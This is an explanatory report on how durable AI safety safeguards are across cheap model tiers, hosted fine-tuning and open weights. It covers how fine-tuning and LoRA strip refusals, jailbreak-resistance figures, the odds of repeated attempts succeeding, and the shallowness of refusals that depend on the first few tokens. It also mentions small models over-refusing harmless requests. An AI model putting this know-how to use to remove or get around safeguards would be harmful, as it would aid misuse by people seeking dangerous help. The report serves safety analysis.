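# Do AI safety safeguards last when models are cheap and can be fine-tuned?

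## What safeguards, model tiers and fine-tuning are

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and so do many coding tools and customer-service systems. The models' training data covers a great deal of chemistry, biology and computer security, so some of what they can write could help a person do serious harm. A safeguard is anything a developer does to stop a model from giving such help, whether by changing the model itself or the system around it.

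Developers mostly design safeguards for the model as they ship it, but many people use a smaller, cheaper version or a copy that a customer or hobbyist has trained further. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for modified models, points out that safety testing often stops at the original model and may therefore overstate its safety. What happens to the safeguards in the copies depends a good deal on who holds the model and on the type of safeguard.

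### Weights, tokens and tiers

Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network act on one another. Training adjusts these numbers in stages. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been trained to refuse requests. After the model has this knowledge, post-training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, using much less computing than pre-training.

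Language models process and generate text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word page is roughly 1,000 tokens. Providers charge for most model use by the token.

A model tier is one of several versions of a model family that a developer sells at different prices and levels of ability. The cheap tiers are usually small models, which need less computing for each token. Customers can also train some of them further. McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning* that OpenAI let every paying customer of its API (a way for one program to send requests to another) train GPT-4.1 nano, its fastest and cheapest model at the time.

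Small models often get part of their ability from distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. The developer needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can therefore spread abilities even from models whose weights are secret, though it cannot by itself produce a student that surpasses the best existing teacher.

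### Three kinds of access

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with their data and code. Three kinds of access matter for whether safeguards last.

Most people use AI models through a provider. They type into an app, or their software sends requests to an API. The model runs on the provider's machines, and users see only the text it returns.

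A hosted fine-tuning service lets the customer upload training examples, which the provider uses to train a copy of the model on its own machines. The customer can send requests to that copy, and has thus changed the model's weights without seeing them. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, existing active customers can run training jobs until 6 January 2027, and the models they have already made will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

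An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so users can run and change their own copy. People often call these models "open source", but usually the developer has published neither the training data nor the training code.

### The layers of safeguards

Developers can build in a safeguard before they train a model by filtering its training data. For example, they can remove virology papers that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, so that the model never learns the material. Filtering is hard because the text comes in many languages, filters make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful depends on who is reading it and why. Bengio and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

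Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Typically, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers also collect prompts that have bypassed the refusals and train the model to refuse them. This training changes how the model responds to harmful requests but doesn't remove the knowledge it would use to answer them.

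An output classifier is a separate system that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. It uses extra computing on every exchange, and some attacks get past it. Account enforcement is a further layer, in which the provider checks who its customers are, looks for patterns of abuse and closes accounts. Finally, a developer can restrict a model, or its riskier functions, to vetted users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes such an arrangement for the model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access and an API followed, and the weights were made public last.

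| Layer | Use through a provider | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | User cannot change what the model learned | Customer can add material by training, if the provider accepts the data | User can add any material by training |
| Refusal training | User can only try to talk round it | Customer's training can weaken it | User can weaken it at will |
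| Output classifier | Provider keeps it | Provider keeps it, and can screen the training data too | Disappears unless the user chooses to run one |
| Account enforcement | Provider keeps it | Provider keeps it | Disappears |
| Access for vetted users | Provider keeps it | Provider keeps it | Disappears once the weights are public |

The safeguards in the right-hand column lose the most when a model's weights are published. A developer can release a classifier with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially switch it off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same point about access rules, which cannot restrict people who already have the weights.

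The developer also can no longer withdraw a model once its weights are public. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete a model, which deters casual users, but existing copies still work.

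Safety training and the filtering of training data both shape a model's weights, so their effects are still present when someone downloads the model. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation still in force after weights are released, but by their own account that is slightly too strong, since elsewhere they rank filtered training data among the most durable defences available. What users can then do to each safeguard is a separate question that has to be tested for each one.

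Closed models with hosted fine-tuning fall between open models and ordinary closed ones. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts their risk much closer to that of open models. This comparison is fair for refusals, because the customer's training can change the weights that produce them. It is less fair for other safeguards, because requests to the altered copy can still pass through the provider's classifier, and the provider can still close the account. The provider can also inspect the training data first, which open-weight developers cannot do, although Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can write data to evade that inspection.

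### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on a few thousand of its contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style.

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt *x* with the answer *y* that the trainer wants. The training adjusts the weights to make the wanted answer more probable, one token at a time. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as making this sum as large as possible over all the examples:

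Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the target answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Nothing in the sum refers to refusals, so they persist only if the training happens not to change them or if someone included examples of refusals in the data.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so no ready-made answers are needed. This suits work where a program can check the result, such as mathematics or code. McKay reported that in OpenAI's version the customer supplies the grader and so decides what counts as a good answer. OpenAI opened the method only to organisations whose identity it had verified. OpenAI's technical reference lists one further method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers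 with one marked as better.

All of this used to need a great deal of hardware, because full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of the cost. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. A model's weights come in large rectangular tables, or matrices. For one such matrix W, the method of Hu and colleagues gives

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is the rank, and the trainer picks it. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, and every entry in the change to W is one number from the column times one from the row. Rank 16 adds together sixteen such patterns. B starts out as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

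A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. An add-on of rank *r* holds *r* times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, a count that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also gives. At rank 16, that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original.

Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Adapting only two kinds of matrix at rank 4 shrank the file that stores the result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The quality matched or beat full fine-tuning on the ordinary language tasks they tried. The trainer can also add BA into W, and the merged model runs exactly as fast as a fully fine-tuned one.

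A change to a very large model can fit in a file smaller than many phone videos, and anyone who has the original model can apply it, though the model itself is no smaller. Small models can be run and fine-tuned without substantial computing power or skill, but Tse and colleagues stress that the largest open-weight models still require both, which for now keeps that work mostly with well-resourced groups.

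### Accidental and deliberate loss

Hossain and colleagues use "tampering" to mean changes to a model's weights or internal activity that weaken its safeguards. (The glossary of Bengio and colleagues instead uses the word for secret interference while a system is being developed.) Hossain and colleagues distinguish malicious tampering, where somebody trains the model in order to remove its refusals, from accidental tampering. For example, the law firm with its contracts may find that its model now answers questions it used to decline, although nobody wanted that and the data contained nothing harmful.

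The defence needed depends on whether safeguards are removed by accident or on purpose. A firm that loses them by accident would like to keep them, so a warning, a check after training or a better default setting may be enough. An attacker will ignore the warning and try different settings until something works.

Tse and colleagues describe attackers ranging from ordinary users, who change no weights, to developers with a single machine and public LoRA tools, to organisations with resources like those of a model developer. Not all of them need skill, because once a capable team strips the safeguards from a model and publishes the result, an ordinary user only has to download it.

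### How researchers measure durability

Durability is how well a safeguard still works after the model has changed. The basic way to measure it is to give the model the same harmful requests before and after the change and score the answers. Researchers need both scores to see how much difference the change made. Hossain and colleagues raised the harmfulness score of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to 0.90, but it was already 0.64 before any changes.

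That score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a test named StrongREJECT. A language model grades whether the tested model complied and how specific and convincing its answer is. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) studies jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal. To separate willingness from ability, the researchers gave jailbreak versions of forbidden requests to a model that never refused anyway, and jailbreak versions of harmless requests to a safety-trained one. In both tests, the jailbreaks that made safety-trained models more willing also made the answers worse. Counting refusals would be simpler than grading answers, but it would miss cases where a model agrees to help and then says nothing useful.

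Fine-tuning can do similar damage, and more thoroughly, so Hossain and colleagues limit how much ability a model can lose. For each model and method of attack, they try 40 training settings. They report the highest harmfulness score among the settings that lower the model's result on MMLU-Pro, an exam in general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth, so a model that starts at 59% must still reach about 53%. When they dropped the limit and maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 59% to 18%. Its harmfulness score made it look dangerous, but a model this broken is no threat even if it agrees to every request.

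The one-tenth limit is a convention. Loosening it to a fifth raised the harmfulness scores further, sharply for two of the small Qwen models. The choice of ability test seems to matter less. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by a tenth or more, scores on four other ability tests also fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases. Harmfulness is harder to measure. Changes in the StrongREJECT score had reasonable correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with changes on three other safety tests, but a model could still look safer on one test than on another.

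Other studies measure durability by how much training a safeguard withstands before it fails. Casper and colleagues mention tokens, training steps and amount of computing among the units used. Thousands of training steps may take only a few minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard that withstands them is not necessarily durable.

None of these scores measures the altered model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one that compares people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to the risk from tools people already have. A model with no working safeguards may add very little if an equally able one is already free to download. But each release changes the baseline for the next, and Bengio and colleagues warn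 that a series of small additions, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

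## Price lists and safety reports for cheaper models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sell several tiers of models at very different prices. Astra is the strongest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 family, followed by Sol and then Luna. Anthropic's main Claude tiers are Haiku, the smallest, then Sonnet and Opus. Google sells Gemini 4 as Hydrogen, Neon, Carbon and Argon. The developers also decide how strong each tier's safeguards are, and the cheapest models do not always get the same protection as the strongest.

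### What each tier costs

Providers charge separately for input tokens (the text a customer sends) and output tokens (the text the model writes, including any reasoning before its answer). OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, while Sol costs $2 and $10. OpenAI described these prices as permanent. Franzen puts Sol at half the token price of Claude Opus 5.5, which makes Opus $4 and $20.

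Anthropic launched its small model Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*. A year later it released Haiku 5.5 at a tenth of those prices. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, notes that the new prices match Luna's for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for longer prompts. Luna's price also rises for very long prompts, but less steeply.

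The tiers can be compared by the cost of one job in which a coding assistant reads 2 million tokens (about 1.5 million words) and writes 200,000 (about 150,000 words). The job costs 2 times the input price plus 0.2 times the output price. For Luna, that is 2 × $0.10 + 0.2 × $0.50 = $0.30. The Gemini prices in the table come from Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
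|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $0.75 | $3.75 | $2.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | $3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $4.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $6 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | $9 |
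| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon, since 1 December 2026 | $4 | $20 | $12 |

The job costs 40 times as much on Opus 5.5 as on Luna. These comparisons are rough, partly because a token covers different amounts of text on different models. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, a page of its developer documentation, says the same text counts as about 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5. With that adjustment, the job would cost about $0.39 on Haiku 5.5, still far below $3.

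Models also differ in how much they write. Haiku 5.5 has an adjustable effort setting, and Willison requested a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at every level. The drawing cost about 0.09 cents at the lowest level and about 3.4 cents at the highest, or 36 times as much, at the same price per token.

Low prices and open weights don't always go together. In Franzen's comparison, Z.AI's open-weight model, GLM-5.3, costs $1.40 and $4.40 through the company's own service. The coding job would cost $3.68, twelve times as much as with Luna, whose weights are secret. Somebody who wants many cheap answers may well choose a different model from somebody who wants one they can alter.

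### Why prices fall

To produce one token, a language model does roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight it uses. A model that uses a tenth as many weights therefore needs about a tenth of the computing and fits on fewer chips. Developers can then use distillation to make a model of that size more capable.

Providers have also found cheaper ways to run models. Franzen reported that OpenAI credited its September price cuts to improvements in running the models and in caching. With caching, the provider keeps the intermediate results from text it has already processed, so it does not repeat the work when the customer sends the same text again. This matters a lot for agents, models that work through a task in many steps and often resend the whole history at each one. Google Cloud charges $0.15 per million cached input tokens on Gemini 4 Neon, a twentieth of the ordinary price.

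Prices reflect competition as well as costs. Anthropic matched Luna's price to the cent about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Some low prices are temporary. Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at half price until the end of November, and Gemini 3.8 Flash will double in price on 1 January 2027.

Changes in list prices understate how fast ability is getting cheaper, because the newer model is usually better too. Anthropic's small models allow a rough estimate for a fixed level of ability. By Anthropic's account, Haiku 4.5 wrote code about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier, at a third of the cost. Haiku 5.5 then cut the token price tenfold and was much more able. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) gives it 1,620 points on a test of office work, against 735 for Haiku 4.5. Work at the level of Sonnet 4 thus became about 30 times cheaper per token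 in about 17 months. As a yearly rate, that is

30^(12/17) ≈ 11

or an elevenfold fall each year. Anthropic itself puts the average saving from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 at around 75%, which is much less than the 90% cut in the token price. With that figure the total fall is twelvefold and the yearly rate is about sixfold. The lower rate is probably closer to what customers experience, since it is an estimate of running costs rather than list prices. Both rates rest on one company's products and its own view of which models are equally good, so they are weak grounds for a forecast.

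### How OpenAI guards each tier

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three tiers: Sol, then the flagship; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the cheapest.

OpenAI rates each model's dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. In biology and chemistry, a model rates High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. In cybersecurity, it rates High if it removes existing obstacles to attacks at scale, for instance by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. The level above High is Critical, which in cybersecurity includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

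OpenAI rates all three GPT-5.6 models High in both biology and cybersecurity. It had never before given a High rating to a smaller, faster member of a model family. The biology rating is a precaution. GPT-5.6 exceeded OpenAI's warning levels on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. The evidence for the cybersecurity rating is stronger. Luna did better on a set of difficult hacking puzzles than GPT-5.4, a flagship that OpenAI had already rated High.

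OpenAI trains all three models to refuse dangerous requests and runs all three behind the same two-stage monitor, a form of output classifier. In the first stage, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on dangerous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model reasons about which category of harm the response falls into and blocks it if the risk is high. Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, so the slower model runs on only a small share of them. If the first stage misses a relevant conversation, the second stage doesn't check it.

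Sol and Terra have an additional safeguard, the activation classifier. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing text. As the model writes, the classifier checks them for patterns that tend to come before harmful content. If it finds one, the system stops sending text to the user while another check reviews what the model has produced, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. On Sol and Terra, activation classifiers also feed the first stage of the monitor, alongside an updated version of the topic classifier from earlier models. Luna has only the updated topic classifier, so there are fewer chances to detect a dangerous conversation.

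OpenAI attributes the difference to the models' different abilities. It also has to train a separate set of classifiers for each model, because activation patterns vary between models.

It is hard to tell how much protection Luna loses, because OpenAI reports results only for the model family as a whole. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations, the whole monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

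The refusals that OpenAI trained into the models are easier to compare. The next table shows the share of answers that OpenAI judged safe, with the monitor switched off, and the share of harmless biology questions that the model did not refuse. "Dual-use" requests have both legitimate and harmful applications. The GPT-6 figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to which OpenAI added an appendix on Sol and Luna in September.

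| Model | Severe biology requests, safe | Dual-use biology requests, safe | Harmless requests, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.950 | 0.911 | 0.978 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.946 | 0.926 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.964 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.985 | 0.962 | 0.958 |

Model size made no visible difference to the scores for severe requests in the GPT-5.6 family. The three scores are within 0.007 of each other, and the flagship has the lowest. OpenAI gives no sample sizes with these scores, so a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

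All the GPT-6 models gave unsafe answers to fewer of the severe biology requests than the old flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 5.7%. GPT-6 Luna, the new cheapest tier, failed on 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol each failed on 0.2%. Luna also refuses harmless biology requests slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, so the company added protections. For example, it trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users its systems have flagged as high risk. Whenever Astra uses tools, OpenAI also monitors it for harmful actions that no user asked for. GPT-6 Sol and Luna again rate High in both areas, and OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so Luna still runs without activation classifiers.

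These are mainstream products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the company put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT in August, with the same ratings and safeguards.

### How Anthropic treats its small models

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), with higher levels requiring stricter protection. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, its cheapest model, under ASL-2, while the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were under ASL-3. It said its tests had found only limited risk that Haiku 4.5 would help anyone produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

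In the same announcement, Anthropic called Haiku 4.5 its safest model yet by one measure, because it misbehaved less often in automated tests than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1. That measure covers what a model does on its own, and a model that scores well on it may still help someone who deceives it. The ASL rating is about what a malicious person could do with the model.

The gap between tiers has narrowed, at least in cybersecurity. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5 has stricter cybersecurity safeguards than Haiku 4.5 had, but somewhat lighter ones than Anthropic's other recent models. Users can do more defensive security work with it than with Sonnet 5.5. It still blocks penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and other techniques that attackers are more likely to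 use. Security professionals can apply to have some restrictions lifted.

Anthropic now rates its larger models in different terms. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places it at CB-1 for chemical and biological risk, the level for models that could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2, the level for help with new weapons. It has the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

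According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which will help with more tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Google Cloud similarly lists "Cyber Permissive" versions of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon beside the ordinary ones, at the same standard price. So a model's safeguards can depend on who the customer is as well as on what the model can do.

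### Should weaker models have lighter safeguards?

The case for lighter safeguards is that they should be proportionate to the danger. Every safeguard blocks some legitimate work, which achieves little if the model can do little harm. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's current models differ widely in hacking ability. With safeguards off, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of challenges requiring a multi-stage attack and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, but a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 managed only 3.3%. A security team that wants to check its own software quickly and cheaply can reasonably complain if Haiku refuses as much as Opus does.

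Using a second model to check every answer might add little to the cost of using Opus but could cost more than Luna itself. Providers therefore have a strong reason to keep checks light on very cheap models, whatever the risk.

The opposing argument is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on where it ranks in this year's range. Small models have been quickly reaching the level of older large ones. Haiku 5.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, at a twentieth of Sonnet 5's token price for short prompts. If a developer classifies its small models by habit, or keeps an old rating while users find better ways to get results from the model, the safeguards will fall behind what the model can do.

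OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6 shows that safety ratings can keep up with the capabilities of small models. OpenAI tested the small models, found that they had reached High and rated them accordingly. Nothing in the published record suggests that Haiku 4.5's ASL-2 rating was wrong when Anthropic gave it. New generations of cheap models are also not always more dangerous. GPT-6 Sol is half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and, by OpenAI's assessment, shows no clear improvement over it in cybersecurity.

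How far a cheap tier lags also depends on the subject. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, GPT-6 Luna scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Sol 50.6%, while human virologists averaged 22.1%. On attacks against recently disclosed software flaws, Luna succeeded in none, Sol in 5.5% and Astra in 31.5%. Lighter safeguards for Luna, the cheapest tier, are much easier to justify in cybersecurity than in biology, where it can answer nearly as many of the questions that worry OpenAI as Sol can. Yet Luna lacks activation classifiers in both subjects. Answering exam questions is very different from making a weapon, so the virology score alone does not show that Luna needs activation classifiers.

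A low price can make a weak model more useful to an attacker, because failed attempts cost little. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Luna produced working attacks for 11.6% of the flaws and GPT-6 Sol for 22.1%, but Luna's tokens cost a twentieth as much. If both models used the same number of tokens, each success would cost about a tenth as much on Luna. That advantage applies only to flaws Luna can exploit, and its score of zero on the recent ones suggests that it can't exploit many of the valuable targets.

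On balance, the proportionality argument is right in principle, but it supports lighter safeguards only where a developer has tested the small model in that field. It must also account for how many attempts a low price allows.

### Do smaller models give way more easily to prompts?

A small model might be easier to trick into complying with a harmful request, because it is worse at recognising one in disguise. To test this properly, a researcher would train models of several sizes on the same data, give them the same safety training and then send them all the same harmful requests. The developers' published comparisons use the same requests for every model, but the models may differ in training as well as in size.

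The most detailed comparison is in the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI had AI models write jailbreaks intended to get past earlier GPT models, then sent the same set to each model in the comparison with the monitor switched off. Half the jailbreaks came from an attacking model whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training, to check whether the GPT-6 models had only learned to recognise familiar attacks. The percentages show how often each model withheld unsafe help.

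| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The cheaper GPT-6 models have clearly weaker safeguards in biology. More than a quarter of the severe biology jailbreaks worked on Luna, compared with fewer than one in fifty on Astra. The two models differed by little more than one percentage point on requests without jailbreaks, so a test using only those requests would miss most of the gap.

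In cybersecurity, however, Luna resisted more often than Sol, by a margin too large to be chance. One possible reason is that Luna refuses more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones, which OpenAI warns may explain some of its higher scores.

Jailbreak resistance differs more between model generations than between tiers. GPT-6 Luna resisted 73.0% of the severe biology jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which costs 40 times as much per token, resisted 10.3%. The test exaggerates that gap because its prompts were designed to defeat the older models. Still, the newer models also did better against live attackers that adjusted their approach during a conversation and were not used in training.

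These percentages describe single attempts, and a low price makes further attempts easy. Suppose a model resists each attempt with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it resists all of *n* attempts is pⁿ. For ten attempts, that gives

- Astra: 0.982¹⁰ ≈ 0.83
- Luna: 0.730¹⁰ ≈ 0.04

Luna would probably resist more often than this calculation suggests, because real attempts are not independent and a model that recognises one attack will often recognise similar ones. On the live service, the monitor also checks each attempt, and the provider can close the account of a user who keeps trying. Still, the calculation shows how a modest difference on single attempts can become a large one over repeated attempts.

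Anthropic's results show the opposite pattern. In one set of tests, the model operated a computer and was asked to carry out surveillance, unauthorised data collection and other harmful tasks. Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of these requests, more than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often among the models it compared in coding and computer-use tests. Opus also helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work. Its low refusal rate may therefore come from a choice to make it more helpful with borderline work, and have little to do with its size.

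Anthropic's small models became much more resistant to misuse in a year. Haiku 4.5 refused 58.9% of the harmful computer-use requests. In coding tests, it refused 66.6% of malicious requests, while Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3%. The two companies' results suggest that small models can be weaker against skillfully disguised requests in some subjects, and that the effort a developer puts into safety training matters at least as much as size. They do not support a general rule that small models are easier to misuse through prompts.

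An unsafe answer from a small model like Luna may also be less useful to the person who obtained it, because Luna is weaker than Astra at most tasks.

### What developers' own tests leave open

Most refusal and jailbreak scores come from tests with the model's outer safeguards switched off. These scores are useful for comparing safety training, but no customer uses the model in that state. Other tests include instructions that many customers don't use. Haiku 5.5 gave a harmless response to 99.71% of harmful requests when it ran with nearly the same standing instructions that Anthropic puts before every conversation in its own app. As Pogorelec notes, it performed worse in conversations about weapons when Anthropic tested it through the API without such instructions. Businesses that build on a cheap model use the API and write their own instructions, or none, and Anthropic advises them to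 add their own safeguards.

Cheaper tiers also get less testing. OpenAI ruled out a Critical cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.6 Sol by running it for days against real, well-defended software. For the cheaper Terra and Luna, it relied on Sol's result, reasoning that they are smaller and had done worse on simpler tests. The outside groups that assessed GPT-5.6's biology and hacking abilities tested Sol.

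Testing the strongest model hardest is sensible, and inferring the smaller models' risks from its results is sound as long as they are weaker in every respect that matters. They usually are, but not always. On a test of practical know-how that biologists seldom write down, Terra scored highest of the three models, at 84.1%. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, so the score may partly reflect how often Terra refused.

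Safety scores also depend on who writes the questions. OpenAI judged 94.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to severe biology requests safe, with the monitor off. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards on and found that it refused 66.2% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. OpenAI reports that the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 82.9%. SecureBio draws its own line between acceptable and unacceptable requests, and the answers it counts as failures vary a good deal in how dangerous they are, so neither organization's score shows that the other's is wrong. But OpenAI's score alone makes the matter look more settled than it is. Outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, have also gotten past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, and OpenAI has worked to close the gaps they reported.

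The ratings and refusal scores apply to models as the developer ships them. OpenAI cautions that its ability tests set a lower bound on what a model can do, and that further fine-tuning, among other things, could bring out more. The refusal scores set neither a lower nor an upper bound on how often a model would refuse after fine-tuning.

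## Theories of why further training weakens refusals

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explains that this kind of training mainly makes a model use some of its existing behaviours more often, and a base model can already write a refusal. The paper's evidence comes largely from research on reasoning, so it applies to refusals only by analogy. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a more general finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training on a related task brings the hidden ability back.

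Safety training can leave harmful abilities in a model, which explains why further training can recover them. It doesn't explain why refusals weaken so easily, sometimes when a customer trains the model only on harmless data. Researchers have suggested that refusals depend too much on the first words of the answer or on a small part of the network, or that there is too little safety training relative to the amount of pretraining data. These explanations overlap, and more than one can be true.

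### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, opened 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested how much of the model's safety lay in those openings. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and went through each answer one token at a time. At every position they compared the next-token predictions of the safety-trained model with those of its base model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

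D = Σ P_safe(v) × log [P_safe(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token *v*, and D is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose the safety-trained model gives "I" a probability of 0.96 as the first token and the base model gives it 0.05. If we lump all other tokens together, D is about 2.7. If the two models' probabilities for a later token are 0.60 and 0.55, D is about 0.005.

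For both Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, the safety-trained version diverged from the base model far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later. Once such an answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

Qi and colleagues also tested base models, which had no refusal training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model learns from ordinary writing that text beginning with an apology usually goes on to decline. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

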